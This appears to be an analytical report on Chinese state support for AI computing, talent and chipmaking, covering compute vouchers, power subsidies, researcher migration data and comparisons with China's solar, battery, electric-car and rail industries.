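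### Vouchers, discounted electricity and state laboratories

Cities began issuing compute vouchers in 2023. The industry ministry's plan that year encouraged local governments to provide cheap computing to small and medium-sized companies and research institutes, which are still the main intended users. Each city decides who is eligible, what share of the bill it pays and the maximum subsidy.

Suppose a city offers vouchers that cover 30% of a company's computing bill, up to 300,000 yuan a year. A startup that rents 800,000 yuan of computing would get 240,000 back. A frontier developer with a bill of 500 million yuan, if it qualified at all, would get the maximum of 300,000, or 0.06% of its bill. The voucher could be what allows the startup to afford testing its product, but it wouldn't change the frontier developer's plans.

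City budgets are modest too. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for "model vouchers". If the compute vouchers covered 30% of each bill, they would support about 167 million yuan ($25 million) of rentals. At $2 an hour per H100, that would rent about 1,400 H100s for a year, fewer than 2% of the H100e at Horinger.

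Vouchers also don't add to the supply of chips. When every good chip already has a customer, a subsidy mostly changes who gets the chip, and the owner may raise the rent and keep part of the subsidy. Vouchers do more good where chips are idle, but The Strategist finds that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western areas. This gives companies another reason to stay near the big cities, which works against the aim of moving computing west. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes other schemes for small companies, such as "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks".

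Since November 2025, data centers that use Chinese chips have been able to get up to 50% off their power bills. The discounts seem intended to support the rules against foreign chips by offsetting the cost of the extra electricity that Chinese ones need. This is a simpler explanation than The Strategist's, which treats the discounts partly as evidence of weak demand for data centers. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400-megawatt site with Nvidia H200s would have nearly 1.8 times the training performance of one with Huawei's servers. Matching it with Huawei's servers would take about 1.8 times as much power, which at half price would cost slightly less than the H200 site's power.

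The discount is worth at most 2.5% of the Huawei site's three-year cost, so it is unlikely to deter anyone who badly wants Nvidia's chips and can get them from buying them. It matters more to an operator who has already installed inefficient chips and must decide whether to keep running them.

State laboratories are a third source of computing. Pengcheng Laboratory has invested in the hub around Guangdong, and Zijinshan Laboratory has invested in the Qingyang cluster. The ministry's 2023 plan encourages research institutes to build computing for major projects and universities to use public facilities, so academic researchers benefit most. China also had 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023, though machines built for weather or physics simulations are often poorly suited to AI.

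These facilities let academics run experiments they could not afford at commercial prices, and they give Chinese chips patient early users. But the companies with China's best models buy or rent their own chips. State laboratories are therefore more likely to help by training researchers and improving software than by producing a frontier model.

### What is a power surplus worth when chips are scarce?

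China's grid can't always use all of the country's wind and solar power, and The Strategist reports that some producers in western China still have to discard more than 30% of their output. Ma (2026) thinks Beijing wants data centers to absorb part of the surplus (*Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*). China's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.9% of the country's electricity, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*.

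The surplus isn't equally useful everywhere. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) reports that technology companies had trouble finding electricity that was reliable, affordable and green enough to meet government targets. Wind and solar output also varies with the weather, while AI data center owners want to keep their expensive chips busy all the time, so they need batteries or other power plants for calm nights.

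Still, electricity isn't what limits China's AI computing today. The amount a country can run is the smaller of two quantities:

usable compute = min(compute of its chips, available power ÷ power needed per unit of compute)

China's AI computing is limited by the supply of chips, so doubling the supply of power would not let Huawei's customers run more of them. Epoch AI's figures for Building 6 at Horinger imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, all 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 3.2 gigawatts once cooling is included. Running them all year would take less than 0.3% of China's electricity.

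Plentiful power makes up for some of the chips' weaknesses and lets companies keep old chips running longer. Developers can also finish a data center before they know which chips will fill it. If Washington again allowed large sales of H200s and Beijing let the chips in, Chinese companies could start using them quickly, while some American developers wait for grid connections.

Power will matter more if China's chip supply grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes chips totaling 12 to 18 million H100e in one year. If those chips needed 2 kilowatts per H100e, about what most of Horinger's computing needs now, that year's production alone would require 24 to 36 gigawatts, roughly as much as all of China's data centers have today. More efficient chips would lower the figure, but adding even half as much in a year would strain most countries' grids. China's experience in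 building power plants and transmission lines quickly could then become an advantage.

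## Where do China's AI researchers and chip engineers come from?

China trains most of its own AI researchers, and most of those who earn their undergraduate degrees there now stay. Chip engineers take longer to train because they learn much of their trade in working factories. The state runs almost all the leading universities, so education could be its biggest contribution to Chinese AI, although much of that education predates its AI plans.

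### From the lecture hall to the company laboratory

Around two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share, according to The Economist. Each year a few dozen of the strongest enter programs such as the Yao Class at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao founded in 2005. Tsinghua opened a similar class for AI in 2019.

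Many more students take ordinary AI degrees. The education ministry approved the first 35 universities to offer an undergraduate major in AI in March 2019 and another 180 a year later. CSET projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Only a small fraction of these doctorates are in AI.

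Frontier teams are small by comparison. DeepSeek credited about 150 people with research and engineering work on its V3 model, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). The study also traces the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's first five major papers. The largest group, 53 people, had passed through the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes. Twenty-one had ties to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua.

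### What did the education ministry's 2018 plan change?

The State Council complained in its 2017 AI plan that the supply of cutting-edge AI talent was "far from meeting demand". The education ministry responded the following April with the *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018). By 2020 it wanted universities to:

- open 50 AI schools, research institutes or interdisciplinary centers;
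- create 100 "AI + X" majors, which combine AI with another subject, such as biology or law;
- publish 50 world-class textbooks;
- put 50 high-quality AI courses online.

The ministry also promised more graduate places and told universities to add AI to their basic computing courses. It could order much of this because it approves new majors and sets enrollment quotas. It encouraged students to go abroad to countries that excelled in AI.

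Universities responded, and within two years 215 of them had permission to offer an AI major. But none of the ministry's four targets measures how many students graduate or what they can do, and universities can rename courses much faster than they can hire good professors.

The 2018 plan also came too late to train most of the people behind China's best-known early models. Students who entered the new majors in 2019 graduated in 2023, and those who went straight on to a five-year doctorate will finish around 2028. Most of the researchers at DeepSeek, which released V3 at the end of 2024, must have started university before the new majors existed, so their training owes more to decades of spending on science education than to AI policy. The plan should have more effect in the late 2020s.

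### Recruiting from abroad

In 2008, the Party launched the Thousand Talents program, which offered senior scientists abroad money and good jobs in China. A branch for researchers under 40, Young Thousand Talents, followed in 2010. American investigators came to see the program as a channel for technology theft, and Chinese officials stopped publicizing it in 2018.

Recruitment continued under other names. The National Natural Science Foundation runs a fund for promising young scientists overseas, and the Qiming Plan recruits experts in sensitive fields such as chips. The Economist reports that such programs offer salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. A good AI researcher could earn far more at an American company, so these offers appeal most to people who already want to return.

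The state is also spending more on the scientists it already has. The National Natural Science Foundation gives selected young researchers 4 million yuan over five years. According to the South China Morning Post, since 2024 the best fifth have been able to get a second grant of 8 million yuan, and half of that group can get a third grant of 16 million, which brings their total to 28 million yuan each.

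In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners with science or technology backgrounds. Applicants don't need a job offer or an invitation from a Chinese organization. China had announced the visa in August, before the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The K visa looked like a direct response because it took effect less than two weeks after the fee was announced. It probably won't change much at the frontier, because Young Thousand Talents was also open to all nationalities and few non-Chinese people took part.

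### Did the Young Thousand Talents program work?

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang examined the program's first four cohorts in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Science, 2023). They first compared scientists who accepted an offer with those who turned one down. Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* (2023) gives these figures for the time of the offer.

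| | Accepted and returned | Declined and stayed abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 339 | 73 |
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Share with a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Average research grants per year | £3,700 | £25,300 |

The program attracted very good young scientists who did not have their own laboratories. HKU (2023) ranked the recruits as a group in around the top 15% of early-career scientists in the United States, and found that those in the top 10% were less likely to accept an offer.

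Shi and colleagues then compared the returnees with scientists who had stayed abroad but had earned doctorates in the same field, at the same university and at about the same time, and had similar early publication records. After returning, the recruits were 27% more productive than their overseas peers, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* (2023). They published fewer papers as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, and many more as last author, usually the head of the laboratory.

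Returnees' larger grants and bigger teams explain most of the gain. Once Shi and colleagues accounted for both, the returnees barely outperformed the people who had stayed abroad. The program's purpose was to give capable people their own laboratories, so this result doesn't mean it failed. Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups, and scientists who expected to do well in China were probably the most likely to accept an offer.

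The program was also cheap. Each recruit received 500,000 yuan and a starting grant of 1 to 3 million yuan, and the whole program used less than 0.5% of China's academic research budget. At the price DeepSeek faced in 2026, one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost at least as much as five of these packages.

That comparison also shows why the findings may not carry over to frontier AI. The gains came partly from biology and chemistry, where a few million yuan can equip a laboratory, but that amount can't buy the computing for a large language model. The first recruits received their offers in 2011, long before such models existed. The program probably did more for AI by supplying professors to universities than model developers to companies.

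### Where did DeepSeek's authors train and work?

Zegart and Johnston found that DeepSeek's first five major papers had 223 authors. They looked up each author in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, and reconstructed their careers from the institutions listed on their publications. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
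| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation in the United States | 49 (24%) | 80 (about 30%) |

Of the 49 people with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and three of those nine were still there. In the larger group, about 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains, and that China can now produce frontier researchers without it.

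Their data support the second conclusion much better than the first. People who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, so a sample of DeepSeek's authors will contain many returnees even if few Chinese researchers return overall. If 100 researchers went to America, 90 stayed and ten came back to join one company, a study of that company would find that everyone with American experience had returned.

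The database also seems to combine records of different people who share a name. Its list of the authors' American affiliations includes Pfizer, a cancer center, a children's hospital and a maker of fuel cells. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although his known education and career have been in China.

The figures for DeepSeek's most consistent contributors raise the same doubt. The first edition identifies 31 people who worked on all five papers it studied, and the second identifies 31 who worked on those five and two more. These should be the same people, but the first edition lists 14 of them as having purely Chinese careers and the second lists only ten. A change in the database seems more likely than four people gaining foreign experience within a year.

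Mistaken matches would usually add foreign experience, so the share of authors who have worked only in China may be higher than 54%. But someone who studied abroad without publishing there would appear to have no foreign experience. The author lists also include data annotators and business staff. The Economist looked at degrees instead and found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had one from outside China. This is better evidence that Chinese universities can train people to do frontier work.

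### Where do leading AI researchers study and settle?

The best data over time come from NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI research conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, summarizes studies of people who published there in 2019 and 2022. The Economist repeated the analysis for the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 people. One of the 2022 figures comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

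| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, still in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions, with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

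China's rise came from producing more researchers and keeping more of them. In 2019, 29% of authors had studied in China and 37% of those were based there, which gives 11% of all authors. By 2025 the shares were 50% and 68%, which gives 34%, close to the 37% that The Economist found. The share who had studied in China grew by a factor of 1.7 and the share of those based there by 1.8, so the two changes mattered about equally over the whole period. Since 2022, nearly all the growth has come from keeping researchers.

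The share of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The Economist calculates that leading researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That projection seems too high, because the share of authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees has almost stopped growing and the share who stay in China can't exceed 100%.

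Most Chinese-educated AI researchers who were established in the United States have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-educated authors in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Two of the ten in China founded companies and two took senior jobs at large technology firms, so a few returnees can matter more than their number suggests. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

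Conference papers are a poor measure of the frontier. Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret. Someone who makes a giant training run more reliable may never write a paper about it. Counts can also depend on how analysts assign people to institutions. AI World changed its method between NeurIPS 2025 and the next major conference, ICLR 2026, because it considered the new method more robust.

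Company staff lists give different results. The Economist studied 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new superintelligence laboratory described half of them as being from China. The two figures are hard to compare because the first includes many people who are not researchers and the second may classify people by birthplace.

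### Chip engineers need years in a factory

An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model and see the result within hours or days. An engineer who changes an early step in making an advanced chip may wait about three months for the finished wafer, which allows roughly 20 consecutive cycles in five years. Factories run many experiments in parallel and test wafers partway through, so engineers learn faster than this suggests, but they still need access to an expensive production line. AI researchers also publish many of their methods, while chipmakers keep their process recipes secret.

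China has relied heavily on people with experience abroad. Liang Mong-song held senior research jobs at TSMC and Samsung before he became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. Within five years SMIC advanced from 28-nanometer to 7-nanometer chips. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with taking memory technology to CXMT.

Hiring a star isn't enough. The chip project Wuhan Hongxin failed even though its chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, was a former head of research at TSMC. SMIC already had factories and thousands of trained engineers who could put Liang's knowledge to use.

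In October 2022, Washington targeted this experience directly with export controls that required "US persons", which includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China. The rule covered logic chips at about 14 nanometers or better, DRAM at 18 nanometers or better and flash memory with at least 128 layers. It applied even if the person handled no American product.

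Within days the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The United States later exempted many Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, leaving Chinese employers as the main target.

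The rule forced people to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship or residency. Some chose their jobs, including Gerald Yin, who gave up his American citizenship. He had worked at Intel, Lam and Applied Materials before founding the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. The rule can't stop Taiwanese, Korean or Dutch engineers from working in China. According to the Reuters report on China's EUV project, recruiters offered experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan and help with buying homes.

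Chinese universities are training more chip engineers too. The education ministry made integrated circuits a separate top-level academic discipline around the end of 2020, which allowed universities to set up their own departments and doctoral programs. A Chinese industry report forecast that chip companies would need about 790,000 workers by 2024 and fall about 230,000 short. Graduates can fill many of those jobs, but they need years of practice before they can run a difficult process or build a reliable machine. The rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 should help, because their engineers can now test their machines in working factories.

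### Is talent still a constraint?

There is now a strong case that China no longer depends on researchers with foreign experience to train AI models. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. That overlooks Yang and the many DeepSeek authors with foreign experience, but the trend is real. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, although nearly half are students. At a leading AI conference in 2026, Tsinghua had 332 papers and the United States accounted for about 32% of the total, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). A country with that many researchers can surely staff several teams the size of DeepSeek's.

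Those who still think talent constrains China point to the top of the field, where the best American laboratories attract people from everywhere, including China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Chinese researchers remain important to American companies despite the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Some recent returnees to China told The Economist that America still had the stronger research environment. But researchers also move to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent.

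The shortage of computing power helps reconcile the two positions. Researchers learn to train large models by training them, and a team with few chips can run fewer experiments. China may therefore have plenty of people able to do frontier work but too few who have done it at the largest scale. The remedy for that is more chips rather than more graduates. In chipmaking, by contrast, the lack of experienced engineers is one reason chips are scarce.

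Beijing acts as if it could still lose people it needs. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (cited in 吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some university researchers.

New exit rules from the State Council took effect on 15 September. They let officials stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes a political scientist in Singapore who says officials can define such activities vaguely. Kyodo reports that the rules target technology executives and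 engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. This is not a general travel ban, and how many families it affects is unclear. According to Bloomberg, one cause was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, which Beijing ordered Meta to undo.

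The limits will probably keep some valuable people in China, but they also give ambitious students a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Researchers already in the United States now have to consider that they might not be allowed to leave again if they return. The Economist's figures on who stays and who returns cover authors at a conference in December 2025, before the limits became public, so they can't show whether the limits have started to change these decisions.

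## Do solar, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail show that China will catch up in chips?

China has caught up from far behind in other industries. Its companies now make most of the world's solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and it has more high-speed railway than all other countries combined. Wang thinks AI is beginning to follow the path of electric cars, and many people expect the same of chips. But the comparison should also include airliners, jet engines and earlier chip factories, on which the Chinese state spent decades with much less success.

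### Solar panels

Chinese companies made 1.6% of the world's solar cells and modules (panels of connected cells) in 2003 and between 27% and 35% in 2007, according to *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010).

The central government had little to do with the early growth of China's solar industry. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm 2023) describes how scientists trained abroad, especially at the University of New South Wales in Australia, returned to their hometowns and started companies with help from local officials. The companies exported more than 90% of their output, because European governments subsidized solar power and Beijing did not yet.

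Chinese solar companies got most of their technology by buying machines. De la Tour and colleagues counted 335 companies worldwide that sold equipment for making solar cells in 2009, including 15 that sold complete production lines a newcomer could run with little experience. Technology licensing was rare. Experienced people also mattered. pv magazine's *Revisiting the history books* credits part of the success of Suntech, the early leader, to Ted Szpitalak, who had spent years buying and setting up largely secondhand equipment for an Australian university's laboratories. By 2007, about five years after Suntech opened its first line, Chinese companies were mass-producing cells as efficient as their competitors'.

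When European demand collapsed after the financial crisis, Beijing began subsidizing solar power at home to save the industry, but the home market grew slowly until 2012. Hundreds of companies stopped operating, and Suntech collapsed in 2013. Local governments remained important. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) attributes 40–50% of the overall changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues to local effects of city policies.

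In 2024 China made 92.3% of the world's solar cells and 86.4% of its modules, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. Its companies now also hold efficiency records, but they earn little from them. The largest lost about 25 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, as Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) reports.

### Batteries

Japanese and Korean companies still led the lithium-ion battery industry in 2010. China had a foothold through ATL, a phone-battery maker that the Japanese company TDK had bought in 2005. According to Harvard Business School's *CATL*, TDK steered ATL toward smartphones and gave it access to customers such as Apple. ATL's founder, Zeng Yuqun, set up CATL in 2011 to make batteries for cars.

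The Chinese state created demand for electric vehicles by paying for electric buses and public fleets from 2009, subsidizing private buyers from 2013 and exempting electric cars from purchase tax from 2014. The International Energy Agency's history *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) reports that sales of electric cars rose from under 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016. By then China had 217 battery makers.

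Officials also kept foreign competitors out. From 2015 to 2019 only cars with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese, qualified for subsidies. LG had just opened a factory in Nanjing that could supply more than 100,000 cars, but it never got on the list and sold the plant, according to Quartz's *China ends policy steering EV makers to local battery firms*. The government still pressed Chinese firms to improve. In 2017 and 2018 it tied subsidies to higher energy density and longer range, which pushed CATL and BYD's battery business into battery types that Japanese and Korean companies made better, according to CSIS's *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*.

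By 2019 the battery industry no longer needed the list. China now makes about 85% of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and two Chinese companies make more than half. Their factories have average yields well above 90%, and battery packs cost 30% less in China than in the United States, according to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026).

### Electric cars

Chinese carmakers had been far behind for decades, even though Beijing had required foreign companies to form joint ventures with local partners since the mid-1990s. Electric cars let them avoid the hardest part of catching up, which was matching a century of engine design, because an electric motor is much simpler than a combustion engine. Mazzocco (2023) adds that Chinese policy coincided with rapid progress in batteries and that many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently. Independent private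 companies such as BYD, rather than the joint ventures, gained the most.

CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) estimates that the government supported electric cars with $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, mostly through buyer rebates and tax exemptions. The true total could be lower or higher. Using the tax authority's figures would cut the estimate for 2023 from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion, but CSIS leaves out cheap land and credit, local governments' investments and subsidies to battery makers. Nearly three-quarters of the money came after 2017, when the industry was already large, so getting it started cost much less than the full total.

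Many Chinese car companies failed. Wang counts 500 electric-car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, roughly 400 of which closed after subsidies began to shrink. CSIS still found about 200 producers in 2024, and City News Service's *It's survival of the fittest in China's brutal electric car market* (2025) reports that at least 24 car companies of all kinds had folded or reorganized since 2022.

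China had electric cars that could compete on cost by about 2019, a decade after the first large public program. It now makes over 70% of the world's electric cars, and BYD overtook Tesla in sales of fully electric cars in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?* estimates that BYD's costs per car are about $4,700 lower than Tesla's in China and that subsidies explain only around 5% of the difference. Most of the difference comes from BYD making its own parts and spreading research costs over more cars. But BYD reached that size partly because the state had subsidized its customers for years.

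### High-speed rail

Japan opened its first high-speed line in 1964 and France in 1981. In the early 2000s few Chinese trains ran faster than 160 kilometers an hour. Chinese engineers built a prototype, the China Star, that reached 321 in a 2002 test, but the Ministry of Railways decided to buy proven foreign designs instead.

In 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited bids for 140 trains. Foreign manufacturers had to work with a Chinese partner and transfer technology to it. They had no other potential customer in China, because the ministry ran the whole network. Alstom, Bombardier and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki won contracts. Siemens asked for too much, won nothing and came back the next year with a lower price.

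The line from Beijing to Tianjin opened in 2008 with trains based on a Siemens design that ran at up to 350 kilometers an hour. In 2010 China introduced faster trains that it had adapted from the imported technology. The Fuxing trains, for which Chinese companies own the main designs, entered service in 2017. Counting from 2004, catching up took six years if adapted designs count and 13 if they don't. By the end of 2025 China had more than 50,000 kilometers of high-speed railway.

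### What the successes had in common

No two of these industries grew in quite the same way, but five conditions recur.

| Condition | Solar | Batteries and electric cars | High-speed rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large demand | Abroad at first, at home from about 2012 | At home | At home, from one state buyer |
| Mature or licensable technology | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Tools for sale | Yes, from many suppliers | Yes | Yes |
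| Costs that fall with volume | Strongly | Strongly | To some extent |
| Hard competition among Chinese firms | Yes | Yes | Little; two state-owned groups made most trains |

Producing batteries in large volumes can greatly reduce their price. World demand grew almost a thousandfold between 2000 and 2025, or about ten doublings, while the price of a battery cell fell by 97%. The price therefore fell by roughly 30% each time yearly demand doubled. Better materials account for some of the decline, but manufacturing practice also lowers prices, and a country that builds most of the factories gets most of that practice.

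Chinese companies in every industry in the table could buy the machines or designs they needed to get started, but home demand and domestic competition each have an exception.

### Airliners, jet engines and the chip drives before 2014

China's first large airliner, the Y-10, flew in 1980, and the government dropped it within a few years. A smaller jet, the ARJ21, entered commercial service in 2016, 14 years after the program began. China founded the state-owned company COMAC in 2008 to build the C919, a competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. The C919 entered service in 2023 with American-French engines and many other foreign parts. COMAC had planned to deliver 75 in 2025 but delivered about 15, while Airbus delivered nearly 800 airliners of all types.

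COMAC had a huge home market for its C919 airliner and suppliers willing to sell it almost every important part, and airliners don't change quickly. But it lacked experience in making hundreds of thousands of parts work together safely, and it could gain that only slowly because it built so few aircraft. It also had no Chinese rival. The threat of losing access to parts came later, when Washington briefly stopped exports of the C919's engines in 2025.

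Jet engines have been harder still. China began developing the WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and depended on Russian engines for many of its fighters well into the 2010s. Its engine for the C919 airliner, the CJ-1000A, had not been certified by the end of 2025. Turbine blades have to survive thousands of hours in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Foreign companies sell finished engines but keep the methods for making such blades secret, so Chinese engineers have had to develop their own through long and expensive tests.

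China's government was also supporting chipmaking long before it created the Big Fund in 2014. In 1990 it launched Project 908 to build a modern chip factory in Wuxi. Officials spent years on approvals and on negotiations for foreign technology. When the factory was finished in the late 1990s, it made chips with features of about 0.9 micrometers, while the world's leading companies had reached 0.25.

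The government moved faster with Project 909, founding Hua Hong, which built a memory factory in Shanghai with the Japanese company NEC and began production in 1999. Then memory prices collapsed, and Hua Hong had to switch to making chips for other firms. SMIC, which started in 2000 with private and foreign investors as well as state support, advanced much further. These efforts gave China companies and engineers it still relies on, but did not make it a leader in chips.

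Made in China 2025 had similarly mixed results. China met many of the plan's aims, but Rhodium Group finds that the country still has large gaps in high-end chips and advanced aerospace.

### How well do chips fit?

The answer depends on the kind of chip.

| Condition | Leading-edge processors | Older-generation chips | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large home demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mature or licensable technology | No | Yes | Partly |
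| Tools for sale | No EUV machines; limits on many others | Mostly | Partly |
| Costs that fall with volume | Yes, but extra production steps remain | Yes | Yes |
| Hard competition | Among designers, but nearly all need SMIC | Yes | Mostly with foreign firms |

Leading-edge processors clearly meet only the first condition. There is enough demand, since Huawei has more orders than it can fill. But TSMC does not license its best processes, and SMIC cannot buy the machines that TSMC uses. Practice should raise SMIC's yields, as it does a battery maker's, but it won't remove the extra exposures that older machines need.

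Older-generation chips, roughly those made at 28 nanometers and above, fit this pattern much better. They control motors, manage power and run household appliances, and China's carmakers need enormous numbers of them. Chipmakers can buy most of the necessary tools from several suppliers, some of them Chinese, and a design can stay on sale for ten years. SMIC, Hua Hong and city-backed companies all compete for orders. As in solar, the likely result is a large Chinese share of world production, low prices and poor profits.

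Memory chips fall between these industries and advanced processors. YMTC started in 2016 and by late 2022 was selling flash chips with 232 layers, about as many as any competitor's. It used American tools, among others, but didn't need EUV machines, because flash makers add capacity by stacking layers rather than by printing finer patterns. In DRAM, CXMT started with designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer. Memory chips also follow common standards, so a phone maker can change suppliers without rewriting its software, whereas moving from Nvidia's processors to Huawei's usually means rewriting some.

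The comparison is weaker for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory that AI needs most. HBM is harder to make, foreign DRAM makers have begun to use EUV in their newest generations, and Washington has tightened its limits on memory-making tools. CXMT can still get much better at making HBM with the machines it has, but it is trying to catch up under harder conditions than YMTC faced before October 2022.

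### A moving frontier and denied tools

A company that is behind can catch up with a fixed target simply by improving. If the target also moves, it has to improve faster than the leader. When both sides improve at steady rates, the time needed is

t = log₂(G) ÷ (1/c − 1/l)

where G is how many times better the leader's product is, c is the number of years the follower takes to double its performance, and l is the number of years the leader takes. If c is no smaller than l, the follower never catches up.

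*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's top data-center chips in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years. The average Nvidia chip in 2026 is about 6.6 times as fast as Huawei's. Huawei's plans imply that its chips will double in speed every year between 2026 and 2028. At that rate, Huawei would match today's Nvidia chips in 2.7 years, but it would need about nine years to catch Nvidia if Nvidia kept up its past pace. If each doubling took Huawei 1.2 years, catching up would take 20 years. The calculation covers only the speed of each chip, not the number made.

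Solar technology improved much more slowly than AI chips. The average efficiency of the main type of mass-produced Chinese cell rose from 21.8% in 2018 to 25.4% in 2024, so a 2018 cell still produced 86% as much electricity as a 2024 cell from the same sunlight. At Nvidia's pace, a chip would become about 18 times as fast in six years. A solar company with slightly outdated machines could therefore sell its panels at a discount, while an outdated AI chip may add more to the cost of electricity, buildings and networking than its lower price saves.

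SMIC's history shows the same problem. It introduced 28-nanometer and 14-nanometer production each about four years after TSMC's equivalent, and 7-nanometer chips some three to four years after, so it progressed rapidly but stayed roughly as far behind. Even companies with unrestricted access to TSMC's factories find Nvidia hard to catch. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD has narrowed the gap, but not enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance.

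Memory has improved more slowly than processors. The size and bandwidth of the memory on Nvidia's chips have doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which is another reason to expect China to catch up in memory first.

Catching up with competitors that keep improving is much harder for a company that is denied the tools it needs. A solar company that fell behind could order a better production line, and it had hundreds of equipment suppliers to choose from. EUV machines come only from ASML. SMIC has to wait for Chinese toolmakers to develop better equipment, and they are themselves behind foreign toolmakers that keep improving.

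### The argument from precedent

The best argument for expecting China to catch up in chips has five premises and is stronger than a list of past successes. Each premise has a counterargument.

1. *China has repeatedly gone from far behind to the lead within about a decade.* It has, in products whose technology it could buy. Airliners and jet engines had state support for longer and are still behind, so the record doesn't show that enough determination works everywhere.

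2. *State support caused those successes, and chips now get even more of it.* The state clearly mattered in batteries and rail. In solar, however, foreign subsidies created the early demand, and private companies led the progress in electric cars. Chips already have plenty of demand, so the money has to produce tools and experience instead, and nobody knows how much that takes.

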